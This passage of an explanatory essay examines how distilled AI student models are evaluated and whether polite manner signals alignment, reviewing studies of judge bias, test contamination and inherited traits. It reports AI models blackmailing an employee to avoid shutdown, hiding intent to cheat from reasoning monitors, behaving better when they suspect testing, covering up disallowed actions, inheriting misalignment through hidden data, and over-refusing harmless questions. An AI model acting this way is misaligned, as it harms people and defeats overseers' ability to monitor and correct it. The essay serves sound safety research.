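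Li, Sun and colleagues had similar success with students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the judges' bias from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. The improvement was much smaller for students of Llama and Gemini. In a separate test with human verdicts, GPT-4's bias towards models such as Vicuna and Alpaca rose slightly after paraphrasing, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

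Rewriting can change tone, which style control doesn't account for. But the rewriting model may also correct a mistake or introduce one. If it changes "probably Dodoma" to "Dodoma", it removes information the reader needed.

### Scoring against known answers

The most direct way to measure competence is to use questions with known answers, because nobody has to judge which response is more appealing. But format can still distort the score. In the October 2026 study, an answer on a science test counted only if it ended with a line in the form "Answer: X". One assistant left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Another assistant lost 18 points on a summary score for 12 tests after the second round of training, mostly because it had stopped using formats the scoring software could read.

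A model judge can handle looser wording by deciding whether each answer matches the known one, but it will make mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for them. People first label a sample of answers as right or wrong. This gives the share of right answers that the judge accepts, *q*₁, and the share of wrong ones that it rejects, *q*₀. If the judge accepts a share *p* of all the answers, the estimated accuracy is

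$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. It accepts 84% of a teacher's answers and 60% of its student's, a gap of 24 points. The formula gives accuracies of 90% and 50%, so the true gap is 40 points.

The formula assumes that the judge spots mistakes equally well in every model's answers. If the student's errors are more polished and the judge rejects only half of them, it will accept 70% of the student's answers. The formula would then put the student's accuracy at 67% instead of 50%. To avoid this, researchers should have people label a sample of each model's answers separately, which takes more work. Lee and colleagues calculate that estimating accuracy to within about five points can take around 200 labelled answers.

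### Using fresh tasks

Testing a student against known answers doesn't help if it has already seen them. Two of the agents in the October study found test questions in the public data they were using to train their models. GPT-6 Astra found them on each of the first two days and restarted from the base model both times. Another agent removed more than 200,000 examples. Imitation data can pass on test answers this way without anyone intending it.

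Problems written after the training data was collected avoid most of this difficulty. Huang, Wang and colleagues used two mathematics contests from 2026. In the first, one assistant solved 66.7% of the problems and NVIDIA's solved 21.7%. The higher-scoring assistant had trained on long reasoning traces, while NVIDIA's answered without a reasoning stage, so the gap partly reflects how much each model wrote before answering. The researchers searched the higher-scoring assistant's training data and found only one of the contest's problems, which had been public before the exam.

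The two contests had only 30 and 33 problems, so a single lucky answer moved a score by about three percentage points. They also covered only one subject, so a student could do well on them and still invent facts about history. To test whether a student has gained general competence, researchers would need new questions from several fields, including some that its imitation data did not cover. They would have to keep replacing the questions, because solutions posted online can end up in the next student's training data.

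## Whether a well-mannered model is an aligned one

New questions with known answers can show what a student model is able to do, but not how it will treat people, which many users judge from conversation. A distilled assistant is usually courteous, admits its limits and declines harmful requests, much like its teacher. One view is that this is weak evidence of alignment, because manner is so easy to copy. The opposing view is that a model learns its manner and its deeper dispositions together, so how it talks is evidence of how it will act.

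An aligned model, in the sense used here, is roughly one that acts as its developers and users would want, including in situations they didn't foresee. The superficial alignment hypothesis uses "alignment" simply as a name for assistant training. The broader sense is too vague to test, so the two sides make it more specific. The sceptics say alignment has to mean conduct that ordinary conversation doesn't reveal, such as whether a model in charge of an email account would threaten someone to get its way. They predict that equally well-mannered models will differ in such conduct. Their opponents say alignment has to mean a lasting disposition that shapes both talk and action. They predict that training a model to discuss ethical problems well will also change what it does with an email account, even if its training never involved one.

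### How much politeness should count

The disagreement is largely about one number, the share of misaligned models that sound polite. Bayes' rule shows why that number matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{polite})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{polite})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{polite} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{polite} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

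Suppose that half of a large group of student models are aligned, and that 99% of the aligned ones stay polite through a long conversation. (All the figures are invented.)

| Share of misaligned models that stay polite | Chance that a polite model is aligned | Chance that a rude model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 9% |
| 30% | 77% | 1% |

If the sceptics are right that nearly 90% of misaligned models are polite, a long and pleasant conversation raises the probability that a model is aligned only from 50% to 52%. If manner and disposition usually go together, the same conversation raises it to 77%, which still leaves almost a quarter of the polite models misaligned. In both cases, rudeness is strong evidence against a model.

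### The argument that courtesy is cheap

A student can pick up its teacher's manner with very little training. The Berkeley students sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT even with the smallest amount of training data reported, and Chen, Perin and colleagues removed toxic language by retraining only a model's last layer. But the imitation loss depends only on the training examples. If none of the examples offers a chance to gain by blackmail, a student that would take the chance and one that wouldn't can have the same loss. Training can therefore perfect a student's manner without determining how it would act in such a situation. A person who chats with the student is mostly testing it on situations its training covered, and tends to overlook errors in confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues' raters did.

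Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, states the gap in this reasoning formally:

$$m(S) \approx m(T) \;\not\Rightarrow\; c(S) \approx c(T)$$

A distilled model may keep its teacher's style of refusing but lose the teacher's judgement about which requests to refuse. It may also keep the teacher's answers but lose the sense of when not to answer. Wang collects other people's results and doesn't claim that every distilled model suffers every one of these losses.

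*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these qualities in distilled reasoning models, including one of R1's students, and in ordinary assistants from related base models.

| Measure | Ordinary assistants | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity score, instructions to avoid toxic language | 13.5% | 13.8% |
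| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions that invite bias | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to judge a harmless moral question | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Refusals to answer about events after training | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Personal details leaked despite examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |

The distilled models' language was almost as clean as the assistants', but they gave stereotyped answers more than twice as often, and nearly five times as often when the instructions invited bias. This is the pattern the sceptics expect. The distilled models also refused many harmless questions and answered questions about events they couldn't know of. On privacy, though, they did better than the assistants in every condition.

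These figures suggest that copying a teacher's reasoning is no substitute for the training that produced the assistants. They don't show that distillation destroyed good conduct the students once had, because most of R1's students never had that training. A summary chart in the same study gives the distilled models a safety score of 20% on adversarial prompts, against 80% for the assistants. The 20% is the only score in the chart that comes from distilled models. The other five come from two other types of training, so the chart as a whole doesn't describe the results of distillation.

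Shubham and colleagues suggest that truthfulness and ethical judgement transfer worse than some other qualities because relevant examples are rare in the text a student trains on, and a small student may use its limited capacity for more common patterns. They also adjusted three small students of GPT-2 to favour ethically acceptable answers. The students' scores for ethical judgement improved by 5% to 9%, while their ability to predict text in the original task changed by less than 2%. A model's ethical judgements can evidently shift while its fluency barely changes, although the tests measured which sentence a model prefers rather than how it behaves.

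Some much larger models have conversed well but behaved badly. In a fictional test of "agentic misalignment", a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude 4's behavior mainly to a gap in its safety training, most of which consisted of ordinary chat without tools. Such training had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but it didn't prepare Claude 4 to act as an agent. Testing it only in conversation would therefore have covered only the setting where its training worked.

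Training can also improve a model's written reasoning more than its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The experiment did not involve distillation, but it bears on distilled reasoning models because a student that imitates such traces would see a teacher that rarely admits to cheating.

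Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, states the sceptical view more broadly than anyone else inside a leading laboratory. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems, which are some of the best-mannered assistants yet built, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The post explains a research team's priorities and isn't an experiment, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

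### The argument that manner and disposition go together

The opposing argument is that a student trained to predict many answers may learn one character that fits them all, such as "a careful and honest assistant", instead of a separate habit for each kind of request. The base model's pretraining text already contained many such characters. If learning one character is easier, the student's courtesy and its conduct come from the same source. The student will then keep that character in situations the examples never covered, and a long conversation with it will give some evidence of how it behaves there.

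The Berkeley student models fit this account in one respect. They learned to avoid toxic language as ChatGPT does, although nobody had selected their training conversations for safety, so they picked up some harmlessness along with the style. This is weak support because avoiding toxic words is itself largely a matter of style, as Kini and colleagues' results on stereotyping illustrate.

Faults are better evidence than virtues of what a student model learned from its teacher, because developers don't deliberately teach faults. If a student picks up its teacher's faults from answers that don't display them, it must be learning more than the surface of the text.

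### Faults that Gemini students inherited

At Google DeepMind, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three odd traits of Gemini 3 Flash in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* The model sometimes expressed negative emotion, and it doubted the date when asked to summarise documents from 2026. It also resorted to blackmail in the agentic misalignment test, which Engels and Nanda call highly contrived.

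To find out where the traits came from, researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model without these traits. They changed only the source of the answers between versions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student showed both date confusion and blackmail. When the answers came from Olmo's own data, or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, it largely showed neither. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which teacher wrote the answers.

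Removing the obvious examples did almost nothing. About 5% to 10% of the prompts involved role-play, and the researchers tried three ways of handling them:

| Answers to role-play prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Blackmail in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Prompts removed | Gemini's | Yes |

Prompts that mention dates had the same effect on date confusion. If a developer deletes the examples that teach a trait, the student apparently picks it up from the rest of the teacher's text, so it also needs examples of another model responding well in the situations where the trait appears. In Google DeepMind's results, Gemini's answers to safety prompts that either Gemini or Olmo had refused made up less than 1% of the data and still increased blackmail.

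Engels and Nanda interpret the blackmail as a product of Gemini's readiness to play a role. A student that learns to commit to roles will also commit to the role of a threatened AI with a secret to exploit. If they are right, a visible conversational habit and a hidden kind of conduct were linked, which supports the second position. But this link is little help to someone judging a model by its manner, because lively role-play doesn't look like a warning of blackmail.

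The results also count against the simplest form of the second position. If a student learned a single "Gemini" character, the three traits should have appeared or disappeared together. Instead, negative emotion depended on the prompts, while the other two traits depended on the teacher. The student also didn't copy each trait at the teacher's strength, since it showed less date confusion than its teacher but more blackmail. Olmo may avoid blackmail partly because it is too weak to identify the opportunity, which makes the contrast between the two pipelines less clear for that trait.

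### Traits hidden in numbers

A trait can even pass from teacher to student through unrelated text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than a list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

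More worryingly, misalignment also passed from teacher to student this way. The researchers took a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code and had it write reasoning traces for mathematics problems. They kept only traces that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on those traces still gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of aligned teachers didn't. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably detect the trait in the text.

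The teacher and student have to share a base model for this to work. Number sequences from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 influenced each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain the condition, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let the student have the shared starting weights, and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount *δ*. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is a small positive step size. The student's movement in the teacher's direction is

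$$\delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small training step to imitate the teacher on any input, even lists of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher in general, or at least not away from it. The argument fails if they start from different weights, because the student's outputs would then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons. The theorem covers only one such step and doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up the teacher's love of owls. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

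Subliminal learning can't be the main explanation for the Gemini results, since Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro began from different weights. It matters more when a company distils one of its own models into a copy of the same base. The student could then inherit a trait that nobody has seen, even if the training set is clean and the student is polite.

### A trait that didn't pass on

A student model doesn't inherit everything from its teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on the financial reasoning of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which avoids topics that are politically sensitive in China. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that builds models for the finance industry, but they have released their prompts, data and evaluation code.

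The test paired each sensitive question with a similar one about another country. Asked about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward, the teacher blamed the weather and poor management and wouldn't give a death toll. Asked about the Soviet famine in Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and put the death toll at three to five million. Four model judges scored the answers for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs about core political topics, the teacher scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese questions than on their counterparts. The unmodified GPT-OSS model scored 0.4 points higher and the student 1.4 points lower, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The student attributed the Chinese famine to collectivisation and inflated grain quotas.

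This is good evidence that a student can imitate a teacher on a narrow task without picking up its political habits. Two features of the study limit how far the result extends. Financial reasoning gave the teacher little occasion to be evasive, whereas the Gemini students trained on many kinds of prompts. The student may also have learned little from DeepSeek, because a copy of GPT-OSS trained on its own corrected answers did just as well in finance.

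### How far good character carries

Developers have an easier task when they want a trait to generalise than when they don't, provided the training data is right. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model then misbehaved in three "honeypots", tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

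| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, every example showed the right behaviour in nearly the right situation, but the model improved only slightly. The examples that worked explained why one action was better than another. The last row gives the strongest support for the second position. In that data, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only talked, but the training still changed what Claude did as an agent with tools.

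The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted an answer to each dilemma, then reviewed it against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote it. Training on the unrevised answers led to misbehaviour 19% of the time, instead of about 1%. Claude had also been told to follow the constitution when writing the unrevised answers, so they were presumably decent advice, and a reader might have struggled to tell which set would produce the safer agent.

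Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, using situations unlike the honeypots. Training on honeypots didn't reduce misbehaviour in this audit, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model can thus pass a well-known test of conduct, much as it can sound polite, because its training covered that case.

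Training on text other than conversations can also change how a model behaves. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers warn that they tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models, and that their audits can't rule out failures elsewhere.

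Claude wrote its own training examples in this work, so hidden patterns of the kind Cloud and colleagues found might account for part of the effect. Google DeepMind's interpretability team avoided most of that uncertainty in a later update, because its teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro and its student was Gemini 3 Flash. The team listed the traits it wanted and showed the relevant ones to the teacher. The teacher then answered difficult requests for advice in keeping with them, and the student trained on the answers without seeing the list. All the training conversations were a single exchange long. The team then tested the student in four unfamiliar settings:

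- As a therapist, it talked with a simulated client who tried to get it to endorse a growing delusion.
- As an agent under pressure to perform, it could reach its goal by breaking a rule.
- As an agent with access to email, it faced a threat to its own position.
- In five-turn conversations, another model tried to make it violate one of the listed traits and changed tactics as it went.

The student improved on all four, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant, with no clear loss of ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report similarly broad improvements in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). AI agents designed training to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models.

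Even in the Google DeepMind study, a sympathetic opening was a poor guide to whether the student would challenge a user's delusions. Many of the training answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team suspected that these openings encouraged the student to go along with delusions. Retraining without those answers cut such openings from 26% to 20% of the student's replies, but it confirmed delusions about as often as before. In separate experiments with documents that described the traits, early versions of the model could state its values well before they reliably acted on them in conversation.

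These findings are compatible with Lindsey's remark that alignment training often generalises poorly. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, some training generalised well and some badly, though all of it taught the model to say and do the right thing in the examples. The second position is therefore right about models whose training taught the reasons for good behaviour and covered varied situations. But a user can't tell from a polite conversation which kind of training a model has had. A model that imitates a teacher's ordinary answers, as the cheap students of 2023 did, sees few explanations of why the teacher behaves well, so there is less reason to expect it to learn good character along with the manners.

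### What to test besides conversation

Good manners don't prove that a model lacks a bad trait, because most conversations never give the trait an occasion to appear. Gemini's blackmail required a secret it could exploit, and DeepSeek's censorship required a question about China. A single clear failure does prove that a fault exists, so testers should look for situations that could trigger one. A developer can start by finding the teacher's faults and then test the student for each of them, even if the training data looks clean.

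Tests with tools and a real temptation to misbehave add the most, since that is where Claude 4's good behavior in conversation was most misleading. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behavior depended partly on the name. A student distilled from Claude and sold under another name might have the same weakness, though nobody has tested that. The tester also has to check that the model is able to misbehave, because in a test of rule-breaking, inability can look like a principled refusal. Google DeepMind found that some training made its students worse at using tools, and that a student that can't use a tool may invent a reason for not using it.

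Longer conversations can reveal faults that a single exchange can't, such as abandoning a correct opinion whenever the user objects. Paired questions, like those about the two famines, help to distinguish a model that avoids painful subjects in general from one that protects a particular government. Tests of refusal also need to pair harmful requests with harmless ones. Kini and colleagues' distilled models declined nearly a third of the harmless moral questions, and their readiness to refuse would have raised their score on a test that counted only refusals of harmful requests.

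At least some of the tests should be ones the developer didn't train on, or the result may be another case like Sonnet 4.5. The tests also have to be believable, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Anthropic has therefore added measures to Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make the scenarios more realistic.

None of these tests can detect a motive that a model neither states nor acts on while someone is watching. Reading a model's written reasoning used to help, but Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. This could be especially useful for a distilled student, because it may also have copied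 its written reasoning from its teacher.
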